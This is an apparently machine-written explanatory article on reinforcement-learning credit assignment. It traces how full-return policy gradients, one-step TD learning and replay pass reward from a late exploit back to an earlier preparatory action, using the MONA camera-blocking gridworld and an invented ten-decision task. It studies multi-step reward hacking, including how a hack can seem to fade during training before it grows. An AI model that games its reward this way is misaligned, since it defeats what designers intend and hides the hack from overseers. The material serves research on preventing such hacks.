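# How reward from a late exploit reaches the actions that prepared it: full returns, bootstrapped values and eligibility traces

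## What does it mean to credit an early action for a later exploit?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. The reward often arrives long after the action that made it possible, so the algorithm needs some way to connect the two. How it does this partly determines whether an agent learns to take an early step that earns nothing by itself but makes it possible to cheat later.

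*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the standard terms. A state is the agent's situation at a given moment. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually with some randomness, and an episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. The full return, or Monte Carlo return, is the sum the agent actually received up to the end of the episode. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 from fifteen steps away and 0.84 from seventeen. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

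A return belongs to one episode, while a value is an average over all the episodes that might follow. The value of a state, V(s), is the return one should expect from that state under a stated policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

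An action's advantage, Q − V, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in a given state. The greedy action is the one with the highest current value estimate. V and Q are defined only once we specify which policy acts afterwards, and this dependence causes much of the difficulty in crediting early actions.

### Reward hacks that take more than one step

Reward functions do not always match what their designers intended. In *MONA*, a paper on the training method of that name, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. They distinguish single-step from multi-step hacks, where a step is a stretch of behaviour that ends with a reward or with a response from the environment on which later actions can depend. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns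 a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe because the people rating its answers like agreement. A multi-step hack is an undesired strategy with a high return in which at least two of the steps are needed together and none of them is enough alone.

One of their test environments is a gridworld, a small board of squares, where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with a box can score twice. Scoring twice is an exploit, an action that earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Blocking the camera is the preparatory action, which earns little or nothing itself but makes the exploit possible.

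Farquhar and colleagues point out that multi-step hacks can be much harder to catch than single bad actions, because there are far more sequences of actions than actions and an early step can spoil the evaluation of later ones. A preparatory action may also look unremarkable to someone who judges it alone.

The definition concerns the strategy and its return. It does not require the agent to have planned anything or taken the first step for the sake of the second. The first time a multi-step hack occurs, it can be a random early action followed by a random late one. It becomes regular behavior if the training algorithm then makes both actions more likely.

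### The credit-assignment problem

The credit-assignment problem is the problem of connecting actions with their distant consequences. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The survey describes the algorithm's task as estimating, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influenced an outcome.

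The survey gives two reasons an outcome can come late. In some tasks, the early action leads to a reward only if the right actions follow. The usual example is the key-to-door task, in which the agent has to pick up a key so that it can later open a door with the reward behind it. In other tasks, the early action alone determines the reward, which still arrives later. The survey's example is a small maze where the first move decides whether the agent ends up with a reward of 1 or 0, so the later moves in a successful episode contribute nothing to its success. An algorithm that assigns credit by closeness in time, as most do to some degree, will tend to reinforce the last of these irrelevant moves before it reinforces the first move.

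Preparing for an exploit is like picking up the key to a door, since the preparation is worthless unless the exploit follows. A long stretch of irrelevant work between the two can also make it difficult to credit the preparation.

Pignatelli and colleagues also separate credit assignment from exploration. Exploration must produce a first successful episode, possibly by luck, and then some more, before credit assignment can extract anything from them. An agent that never learns an exploit may have failed at either, and the two failures look the same from outside. They call it a fundamental open question how small a share of successes a given method can learn from, and cite several studies in which common algorithms struggled to extract a reliable signal from a few isolated successes.

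In language model training, the distance between an action and its reward has become large. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in this setting, describes agents that work through ten to more than a hundred turns, each with a model response and a reaction from the environment, and often receive a single reward at the end. A hard mathematics problem can take more than 30,000 tokens (word fragments that the model writes one at a time), and the algorithm may treat each token as a separate action.

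It is less clear whether long tasks bring more multi-step hacking. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking by coding agents, found that its reward-hacking gap grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But program size doesn't measure how many decisions an agent makes, and the paper attributes the growth to the number of parts that have to work together. The result therefore shows that large tasks leave more room for hacking, but not that early steps prepared it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility of exploits built from a sequence of intermediate actions, but only as a subject for future work.

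There are three main families of methods for passing reward back:

- **Full returns.** The algorithm waits for the end of the episode and judges each action by the whole sum that the agent received from that point on. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, can work in this way.
- **Bootstrapping.** The algorithm updates one value estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. In one-step temporal-difference (TD) learning, the TD error is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current one. A learned function that supplies such estimates is a critic.
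- **Eligibility traces.** The algorithm keeps a decaying record of past states or actions, so that one TD error can update many of them at once. A setting λ, from 0 to 1, moves the method from one-step bootstrapping to full returns.

### The ten-decision task

An invented task, small enough to work out by hand, has the features that matter. Each episode consists of ten decisions.

At decision 1 the agent can prepare, for a reward of −0.2, or not prepare, for a reward of 0. Decisions 2 to 9 are routine and give no reward. At decision 10 the agent can finish honestly for a reward of 1 or, only if it prepared, exploit for a reward of 2. The state records which decision the agent has reached and whether it prepared. Rewards are not discounted.

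The starting policy prepares in 5% of episodes. After preparing, it exploits 10% of the time and otherwise finishes honestly. It therefore prepares and then exploits in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of episodes, or 1 in 200.

| Course of the episode | Total reward | Average number in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation, honest finish | 1.0 | 190 |
| Preparation, honest finish | 0.8 | 9 |
| Preparation, exploit | 1.8 | 1 |

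If the designers don't want the agent to use the exploit, the best strategy in this task is a multi-step reward hack in the sense above. The agent can't use the exploit without preparing, and preparing without then using it earns less than honest work. The small loss of reward from preparing matters because without it, preparing could never do worse than honest work, and nothing in the rewards would lead an algorithm to discourage it.

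Leaving out the discount (γ = 1) means that any weakening of the credit on its way back comes from the learning method. With γ at 0.8, for instance, the extra reward of 1 for exploiting would shrink to about 0.13 over the nine steps back to decision 1. That is less than the reward lost by preparing, so honest work would be the best policy and there would be no hack to learn.

### Two choices that are easily confused

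Under the starting policy, on average nine in ten episodes with preparation end with 0.8 and one ends with 1.8, so the mean is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for not preparing. Since the policy rarely prepares, the value of the starting state is 0.995, and the advantage of preparing is 0.9 − 0.995 = −0.095. Even an exact estimate of this advantage would lead the algorithm to make preparation less frequent.

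Now suppose the agent will exploit whenever it can. Preparing in the same state is then worth 1.8, against 1.0 for not preparing. Both this value and the earlier value of preparing are correct, but they are based on different behaviour at decision 10. Similarly, Pignatelli and colleagues point out that picking up the key has no meaning if the policy does not go on to open the door.

If the agent exploits with probability p after preparing, preparation is worth 1 + p − 0.2, which is more than 1.0 when p exceeds 0.2. The starting policy has p = 0.1, so an algorithm that evaluates preparation assuming the agent's own behaviour should favour it only once the exploit has become more than twice as frequent. An algorithm that assumes the best known behaviour should favour preparation as soon as its estimates rank the exploit above the honest finish.

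The choice of whose future behaviour the estimate assumes is separate from the choice between full returns and bootstrapping. Murphy describes a method for each of the four combinations. Sarsa is a TD method whose target uses the action the agent will actually take next. Q-learning is the same except that its target uses the greedy action. Among full-return methods, plain Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns the agent received, while importance sampling reweights the same episodes according to how likely a different policy would have been to produce them. In the ten-decision task, for a policy that always exploits, importance sampling would give each exploiting episode among the prepared ones a weight of ten and each honest finish a weight of zero.

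| Long-run estimate for preparing at decision 1 | Agent's own future behaviour | Best known future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full returns | Monte Carlo estimation: 0.9 | Monte Carlo with importance sampling: 1.8 |
| Bootstrapping | Sarsa: 0.9 | Q-learning: 1.8 |

The figures are for an agent that keeps following the starting policy, after enough episodes for the estimates in the algorithm's table to settle. The figures are the same within each column. The left column contains on-policy methods, which learn about the policy that produced the data, and the right column contains off-policy methods, which learn about a different policy. Eligibility traces fall between the two rows.

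Moving across a row changes the quantity being estimated, while moving down a column changes how fast the estimate settles, how much it fluctuates on the way and, once a neural network replaces the table of values, what errors it picks up. Comparing policy gradients on full returns with Q-learning changes both row and column. If the Q-learning agent learned to prepare and the policy-gradient agent did not, the assumption of greedy behaviour at decision 10 could explain the difference without any contribution from bootstrapping. Isolating the effect of bootstrapping would require comparing Monte Carlo estimation with Sarsa, or Q-learning with its importance-sampled counterpart.

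## How do full-return policy gradients credit the preparation?

A policy-gradient method adjusts the numbers that define its policy, θ, in the direction that raises the average return. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic version. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) classes it as a Monte Carlo algorithm because it estimates returns from complete episodes played under the current policy. REINFORCE has no critic, so the actions that prepared the exploit get their credit directly from the rewards summed at the end of the episode.

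### Deriving the update

Let P(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces episode τ, and R(τ) the return of that episode. The average return J is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. The agent can't differentiate this directly, because P(τ) depends partly on the rules of an environment it doesn't know. Murphy gets around the problem with the identity ∇P = P ∇log P, which turns the gradient into an average over episodes:

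∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) R(τ) = E[∇log P(τ) · R(τ)]

The logarithm turns the probability of the episode into a sum, with one term for each action and one for each response of the environment. Only the action terms depend on θ, so the unknown rules drop out:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · R(τ) ]

The factor ∇log π(a|s), called the score, is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely in state s. REINFORCE plays an episode, multiplies each action's score by the return, adds up the results, and moves θ a small step in the direction of the sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to supervised learning in which the labels are the actions the agent took, weighted by how well they turned out.

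In this form, the reward at decision 1 also multiplies the score of decision 10, which can't have influenced it. Such terms add noise but average to zero. In any state, the average score is

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of the actions always sum to one. A past reward is already fixed when the agent acts, so multiplying the score by it still gives zero on average. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this fact to remove all the rewards that came before an action. What remains is the reward-to-go, Gₜ, which is the full return from step t onwards.

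The same identity allows the algorithm to subtract a baseline b(s), any number that depends on the state but not on the action chosen there:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged but can greatly reduce the variance of the gradient estimates. A common choice is V(s), which makes Gₜ − V(sₜ) a one-episode estimate of the advantage. Language-model training often uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt instead.

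The ten-decision task shows how much a baseline can help. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each action in each state, and converts the logits to probabilities with softmax (each probability is proportional to e raised to the logit). For the logit of preparing, the score is 0.95 when the agent prepares and −0.05 when it doesn't. The average gradient is −0.00475 with or without a baseline, but subtracting the starting state's value of 0.995 lowers the variance of a one-episode estimate from 0.043 to 0.0044. The algorithm needs about 7,600 episodes without the baseline, and about 790 with it, for the average gradient to be two standard errors from zero.

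### What one episode teaches

Under the starting policy, the value of the state is 0.995 at decision 1. After preparation, it is 1.1 at every later decision, since the agent will get 1 and has a 10% chance of getting 1 more. Without preparation, it is 1. Subtracting these baselines from the return gives the credit each action receives in a single episode.

| Course of the episode | Decision 1 | Each of decisions 2 to 9 | Decision 10 |
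|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation, honest finish | +0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation, honest finish | −0.195 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Preparation, exploit | +0.805 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

The preparation receives a credit of 0.805 in the first episode that contains both steps. The credit doesn't have to pass back through the eight decisions in between, and it would be the same if there were eighty.

The routine decisions receive 0.9 each, as much as the exploit itself, although they contributed nothing. REINFORCE can't distinguish them from the exploit within one episode, but the error cancels over many episodes. Among ten prepared episodes, on average one gives a routine action +0.9 and nine give it −0.1, which sums to zero. The preparation's credits, one of +0.805 and nine of −0.195, sum to −0.95, so on average the algorithm makes preparation less likely, even though the one episode where the exploit worked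 strongly reinforced it.

### Preparation falls before it rises

Let p be the probability of preparing and q the probability of exploiting once prepared. As before, preparing raises the expected return only when q exceeds 0.2, so updates tend to lower p until then. In prepared episodes, the exploit always gives 1 more reward than the honest finish, so q rises from the start. Whether the agent learns the two-step hack depends on whether q reaches 0.2 while the agent still prepares often enough to learn from prepared episodes.

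With exact gradients, one can calculate the whole course. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, give the gradient for a softmax policy with separate logits. It is the product of how often the agent visits the state, the probability of the action and the action's advantage. Here this yields

- p(1 − p)(q − 0.2) for the logit of preparing, initially −0.00475
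- p·q(1 − q) for the logit of exploiting, initially +0.0045

The alternative action in each state has the opposite gradient, so the difference between the two logits moves twice as fast. For a small step size η, used for every logit, the probabilities change per update by

Δp = 2η p²(1 − p)²(q − 0.2)

Δq = 2η p q²(1 − q)²

Dividing the first by the second removes the step size and leaves an equation that relates p to q:

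dp/dq = p(1 − p)²(q − 0.2) / [q²(1 − q)²]

Collecting p on one side and q on the other and integrating shows that these two expressions must change by equal amounts:

ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p)

0.6 ln(q/(1 − q)) + 0.8/(1 − q) + 0.2/q

As q rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the second expression falls from 1.571 to 1.168. The first must therefore fall from −1.892, where p = 0.05, to −2.294, where p = 0.0346. Preparation drops from 5% to about 3.5% of episodes before it starts to rise. The table gives later points on the same curve and the number of updates needed to reach them with a step size of 0.1.

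| Exploits once prepared (q) | Prepares (p) | Exploits in all episodes | Updates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 15% | 3.7% | 0.6% | about 510 |
| 20% | 3.5% | 0.7% | about 860 |
| 30% | 3.9% | 1.2% | about 1,270 |
| 39% | 5.0% | 2.0% | about 1,480 |
| 80% | 45% | 36% | about 1,830 |

Preparation returns to its starting frequency only when the agent exploits in 39% of prepared episodes, almost four times the initial rate. After that, increases in preparation and exploitation speed each other up, and within another 350 updates the agent prepares in nearly half of all episodes. Preparatory actions become rarer for the first 860 updates, so someone who counted only those actions might conclude that training was removing the hack.

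The depth of the dip depends on the optimiser. The plain gradient for the exploit contains the factor p, so the agent learns slowly about a state it rarely reaches. The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, removes this factor, and the same calculation then dips only to 4.8%.

Li and colleagues prove that this kind of dependence can slow learning far more in a long chain. They constructed a task with at most three actions per state in which the best action in each main state keeps losing probability until the agent has nearly learned the best action two states further down the chain. If learning that later state takes time t, learning the earlier one takes at least roughly t^1.5. Even with exact gradients and an initial policy that picks all actions equally often, the total time can grow faster than exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Because they designed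 the task to be hard, the result is weak evidence about typical training, but it suggests that plain policy gradients could be very slow to learn a hack with many dependent preparatory steps. Natural policy gradients avoid this worst case, since known bounds on their number of updates grow only polynomially with the effective horizon.

### How the process can end before the turn

With exact gradients, the turn in the ten-decision task always happens eventually, because softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of episodes, so the turn may not happen.

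In a batch of 200 episodes, the starting policy produces one exploit on average, but 37% of such batches contain none. In those batches, preparation only lowers the return, so the update reduces its probability more than the exact gradient would. A few such batches with a large step size can make preparation so rare that the agent stops collecting evidence about the exploit. But two or three exploits in an early batch may raise q past the threshold without much of a dip.

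Without a baseline, an honest finish after preparation has a positive return of 1, so each one the agent samples makes honest finishing more likely and the exploit less likely. Only the larger return of 2 in the rarer exploiting episodes reverses this on average. With a baseline of 1.1, the honest finish is 0.1 below the baseline, so the update makes the exploit more likely even in a batch where the agent never exploited.

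A larger penalty for preparing has a disproportionate effect. Suppose preparing reduces reward by 0.5 instead of 0.2. The hack still earns 1.5 against 1 for honest work, but preparing now raises the expected return only when q exceeds 0.5. By the same calculation, the probability of preparing falls from 5% to 0.16%, or about one episode in 630, and takes roughly twenty times as many updates to start rising again. Near the bottom, almost three quarters of batches of 200 episodes would contain no preparation at all. A training run of ordinary length could well end there, and the agent would look as if it had learned to work honestly.

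### Rewards between the two steps

The routine decisions discussed so far give no reward. In most tasks, though, the agent gains or loses reward along the way, and a full return includes all of it.

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, studied tasks with the same outline: an early phase without reward, a long unrelated phase with many small rewards, and a last phase whose reward depends on the first. They define the signal-to-noise ratio of the early phase's gradient estimate as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. Without discounting it is approximately

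(average gradient)² / (variance of the middle rewards × C + variance without the middle phase)

where C doesn't depend on the rewards. Averaging over more independent episodes raises the ratio in proportion to their number.

For the preparation logit in the ten-decision task, C is p(1 − p) = 0.0475. Suppose each routine decision brings +1 or −1 at random, whatever the agent does. The eight rewards have a total variance of 8, which raises the variance of the gradient estimate from 0.0044 to 0.384. Detecting the preparation's effect at two standard errors then takes about 68,000 episodes instead of 790. With eighty routine decisions, it takes about 670,000. The variance and the number of episodes needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of routine decisions, while the average credit for the preparation stays the same.

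These figures apply to the starting policy, where preparing makes a difference of only −0.1. If the agent always exploited after preparing, the difference would be +0.8, and with eight noisy decisions, about 1,100 episodes would be enough. The effect is hardest to detect early in training, when the exploit is still rare.

A baseline at decision 1 can't remove this noise, because the baseline depends only on what is known before the agent acts, and the random rewards come afterwards. Discounting can reduce it, but *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that heavier discounting biases the estimate as it lowers the variance.

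Hung and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a version of the key-to-door task where the agent collects apples after picking up the key and before reaching the door. Agents with a standard recurrent network and no discounting learned to fetch the key when the total reward from apples varied little, and did worse as it varied more. In a second task, the agent first had to find a coloured square that it would need to recognise later. An agent with an external memory learned this when the apples were worth nothing, and learned it more slowly when they were worth one point each. With five-point apples and a variance of 630, none of the standard agents learned to look for the square. All these agents bootstrapped from a learned value function, so the experiments support the point about noise but don't measure pure full-return learning.

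Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, a paper on a method for moving delayed rewards closer to the actions that caused them, analyse where the variance of a full return comes from. Without discounting, the variance of the return after an action is the sum of three parts:

- the variance of the immediate reward
- the variance in value due to which state and action come next
- the average variance of the return from there onwards

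The third part carries late variance back, undiminished, to every earlier step that can lead to it. In the original task, without the random routine rewards, the choice at decision 10 gives the return of a prepared episode a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The estimates for the preparation and for all eight routine decisions each include the full 0.09. Averaging over n episodes divides this variance by n.

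Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that the number of estimates affected by one late source of variance can grow exponentially with the delay, because each state may have several possible predecessors. The growth becomes linear once the variance has spread to all the states that the agent can reach at a given step. The result doesn't mean that the variance of each estimate grows exponentially. The ten-decision task has only one state at each step between the preparation and the exploit, so the number of affected estimates grows linearly from the start.

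An experiment by Arjona-Medina and colleagues isolates the problem of noise. The agent's first action decides which of two branches it enters. Chance alone then moves it between states that add to or subtract from a reward given at the end. These contributions average to zero, leaving only a bonus for the better first action. A Monte Carlo learner, which estimated action values instead of using a policy gradient, needed an average of about 10,900 episodes to learn the right choice with a delay of 10 steps and about 73,200 with a delay of 50. The spread between runs was nearly as large as the averages. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest that their method's advantage over Monte Carlo grows exponentially with the delay in this task, but the number of episodes rose about sevenfold for a fivefold increase in delay, which is much closer to the proportional growth that accumulating noise would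 produce.

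## How does one-step temporal-difference learning pass the reward back?

With full returns, the preparation gets credit for the exploit's reward in the first episode that contains both. In that episode, one-step TD learning credits only the exploit. The reward then moves back through the table of estimates, one decision at a time, until it reaches the preparation.

### Three update rules

TD(0), the basic version, estimates the values of states. After each action, it moves the estimate for the current state part of the way towards the reward plus the estimate for the next state:

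V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The expression in brackets is the TD error. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The algorithm can compute this target at every step (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

Sarsa and Q-learning do the same for the values of actions, and differ only in the next action that the target assumes:

Sarsa: Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

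Q-learning: Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

### One decision per episode

Suppose the agent in the ten-decision task prepares and then exploits in every episode. All estimates start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the algorithm updates the decisions in the order they occur. Sarsa and Q-learning then produce the same estimates.

In the first episode, the estimates for decisions 2 to 9 don't change, because the reward and the next estimate are both zero. The exploit's estimate rises from 0 to 0.2, a tenth of its reward. In the second episode, decision 9's estimate rises to 0.02, a tenth of the exploit's earlier estimate of 0.2, and the exploit's estimate rises to 0.38. Decision 8's estimate first changes in the third episode. The exploit's reward first reaches decision 1 in the tenth episode, where it adds 2 × 0.1¹⁰, or two ten-billionths, to the estimate.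 In a simulation in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the TD error also moves gradually from the reward to earlier states, which resembles recordings of dopamine activity.

There is an exact formula for how much of the reward has arrived. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the TD update as a weighted average, with weight 1 − α on the old estimate and α on the target. Let f(m, d) be the share of the exploit's reward held by a decision after m passes along the path, where d is 1 for decision 10 and 10 for decision 1. When the algorithm updates a decision, the next decision still has its estimate from the previous pass, so

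f(m, d) = (1 − α) f(m−1, d) + α f(m−1, d−1)

Here f(m, 0) = 1, which stands for the reward itself, and f(0, d) = 0 for every decision. Now take a coin that lands heads with probability α. The chance of at least d heads in m tosses follows the same rule: if the last toss is tails, the earlier ones must contain d heads, and if it is heads, they need only d − 1. The starting values match too, which gives

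f(m, d) = P(Binomial(m, α) ≥ d)

| Passes | Share at decision 10 | Share at decision 5 | Share at decision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 88% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 99% | 38% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 94% | 55% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 94% |

A full-return update with the same step size would give every decision the share that decision 10 has here. The preparation's estimated value would reach 52% of the exploit's reward after 7 passes, while one-step TD takes about 100 passes to bring it to 55%.

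The loss of 0.2 from preparing occurs at decision 1 itself, so it lowers the estimate for preparing immediately. The estimate falls at first and stays below zero for 63 passes, although each pass earns a total of 1.8. If the agent already values not preparing at its correct 1.0, the estimate for preparing overtakes that value after 105 passes, whereas with full-return updates it would take 8.

### What later episodes have to contain

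In the actual task, the agent prepares in 10 of 200 episodes and exploits in only 1. A full-return method learns nothing about the exploit's reward from an episode in which the agent prepares but finishes honestly. TD learning can still pass back credit for the exploit in such an episode, because earlier exploits have already changed the estimates along its path. After the first exploit, later episodes only need to pass through the prepared states for the value to keep moving back.

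Suppose TD(0) sees one exploit and then only honest finishes after preparation. The exploit's extra reward of 1 raises the estimate at decision 10 by 0.1. By the same coin argument, after m more prepared episodes the increase at decision 2, the first prepared state, is 0.1 × P(Binomial(m, 0.1) = 8). This increase peaks at about 0.015 after 80 prepared episodes, which the starting policy takes about 1,600 episodes to produce. A full-return update would raise the estimate at decision 2 by 0.1 immediately, and each later honest finish would shrink that increase by 10%. Summed over all later prepared episodes, the increases at decision 2 are the same for both methods, but those from one-step TD are spread over a much later period.

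Sarsa needs a second exploit to pass the reward from decision 10 to decision 9, because its target at decision 9 uses the action that the agent takes at decision 10. After that, any prepared episode can pass the reward from decision 9 to earlier decisions. In Q-learning, an honest finish doesn't change the exploit's estimate, so once that estimate is the highest at decision 10, every prepared episode passes it back, however the episode ends.

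In all three cases, value stops passing back to earlier actions if the agent stops preparing. An agent that acts on its own estimates may stop preparing, because for a long time those estimates make it look like a loss.

### Step size, replay and the order of updates

The ten decisions and the small step size both contribute to the delay. With a step size of 1, the whole reward would reach decision 1 in ten passes, but each new episode would overwrite what was learned from earlier ones, so this step size is unsuitable when outcomes vary.

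Some algorithms shrink the step size instead, using 1/n at the nth visit so that each estimate is the plain average of its targets. The coin then lands heads with probability 1/n on toss n, so the expected number of heads grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses. Decision 1's estimate would reach half the exploit's reward after roughly 8,700 passes, and each additional decision before the exploit would multiply that number by about 2.7. More generally, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* that the convergence time of Q-learning can grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) when step sizes are 1/t, but grows only polynomially when they are 1/t^ω, where ω lies between ½ and 1.

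With experience replay, a pass can reuse a stored episode instead of requiring a new one. The algorithm stores transitions (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a buffer and updates on them repeatedly. The binomial formula depends on the number of updates, so replaying one stored exploit episode 100 times brings 55% of the reward to decision 1 without a second exploit. Most systems, however, don't replay whole episodes in order. If the algorithm draws single transitions at random from a buffer of N, and only one stored episode contains the preparation, it has to draw that episode's ten transitions from last to first before any of the reward reaches decision 1, which takes 10N draws on average.

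Replaying an episode from its end to its start removes this wait. *A Tighter Convergence Proof of Reverse Experience Replay* (2024) explains that this helps because each update can use the newest estimate for the next state. *ReversedQ* (2026) replaces the forward pass of an episodic Q-learning method with a backward one.

How much reversing the update order helps depends on the step size. In reverse order, the share of the reward that has arrived after m passes is P(Binomial(m + d − 1, α) ≥ d), the same as after m + d − 1 forward passes. Reversing therefore saves d − 1 passes, which is nine for decision 1. With a step size of 0.1, half the reward reaches decision 1 after 88 passes instead of 97, so the order hardly matters. With 1/n step sizes, each first visit copies its target in full, so a single reverse pass carries the entire reward to decision 1. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit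 Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an equivalent method, which averages over visits but uses the estimates from the end of the episode.

*Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) reports that updating in reverse order often accumulates overestimates and worsens performance in DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network supplies the estimates. DQN therefore samples transitions at random.

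### Is the delay exponential?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues state a much stronger result in the RUDDER paper, that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the reward's delay. Their theorem assumes that all estimates start at zero and that the only reward comes at the end of the episode. An action i steps before the last one then receives its first update no earlier than i episodes after the first reward, and that update is α^(i+1) times the reward. For decision 1, α^(i+1) is the factor of 0.1¹⁰ found above.

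The theorem fixes the size of the first update, but later updates can be far larger. On the repeated path, the share of the reward that has reached decision 1 grows from one ten-billionth after 10 passes to more than half after 100. Half the reward takes roughly d/α passes to reach decision 1, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the distance. A longer path also has more updates per pass, so the total number of updates grows roughly with the square of the distance.

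Arjona-Medina and colleagues set aside the case of an agent that always travels the same sequence of states. For that case they cite earlier work that found faster than quadratic growth with a constant step size and an exponential result with step sizes of 1/i. Their own claim concerns agents that travel along random sequences, because the environment is random or because they explore. For these agents, the reward can move back only through states they revisit, and revisits may be rare. The prepared states of the ten-decision task form a single chain, so the task belongs to the easier case. Language models and robots seldom meet exactly the same state twice, but their neural networks generalise between similar states, so neither tabular result applies to them directly.

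The experiments in the RUDDER paper don't establish how one-step learning passes the reward back, because their TD methods used eligibility traces with λ = 0.9.

### Small errors that add up

One-step learning has a second weakness that more training may not remove. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, analyse a chain of states in which the policy and the environment involve no chance. Let Qₜ be the estimate at step t, Q*ₜ the true value under the policy and δₜ the TD error. Without discounting, the true values satisfy Q*ₜ = rₜ + Q*ₜ₊₁. Subtracting the estimate from both sides gives

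Q*ₜ − Qₜ = (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁ − Qₜ) + (Q*ₜ₊₁ − Qₜ₊₁) = δₜ + (Q*ₜ₊₁ − Qₜ₊₁)

The same equation holds at the next step, and so on to the end of the episode, where the value is known exactly. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving

Q*ₜ − Qₜ = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + … + δ at the last step

An estimate falls short of the true value by the sum of all later TD errors. This identity holds for any critic at any point in training. Xu and colleagues write it with the signs reversed and call the terms one-step residuals.

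The training loss of a TD critic is the average of the squared TD errors, so it can be small even when the errors add up to a large number. After 50 passes along the repeated path of the ten-decision task, no TD error is larger than 0.37 and the average squared error is 0.05. But the errors all have the same sign and add up to 1.95, which is the difference between the estimated value of preparing, −0.15, and its true value, 1.8.

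In a table these errors disappear with more passes. A neural network usually keeps some, because it can't represent every value exactly, because training stops, or because it learns from targets that lag behind. How fast the leftover errors add up depends on how they relate to each other:

- If they are random, with an average of zero and little correlation between steps, the typical error at the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.
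- If they all have the same sign and a fixed size, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Xu and colleagues give the example of a critic that shrinks its values towards zero in a task where every reward is negative.
- If errors at different steps tend to cancel, it grows more slowly than the square root.

If each step adds a random error of typical size 0.1, the estimate at the start would typically be off by about 0.3 after ten steps and 3 after a thousand. An error of 3 would hide the 0.8 advantage of preparing for an agent that always exploits. A discount limits the accumulation to about 1/(1 − γ) steps, but it also shrinks the distant reward.

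### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests for this accumulation in a task where every true value is known. The task is a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The training data covered all states and actions evenly, so the agent didn't need to explore.

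One version of DQN was trained with one-step targets, and another with targets that added up 64 rewards before using an estimate. As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap widened with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower target updates helped little or not at all.

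Slow propagation alone probably doesn't explain this result. DQN takes its targets from a target network, a copy of the critic that moves a small fraction (here 0.005) of the way towards the critic at each training step. If the critic fitted its targets perfectly at each step, the binomial formula would apply with α = 0.005, and a value would need about 820,000 training steps to cross 4,096 states, far fewer than the 5 million for which Park and colleagues trained.

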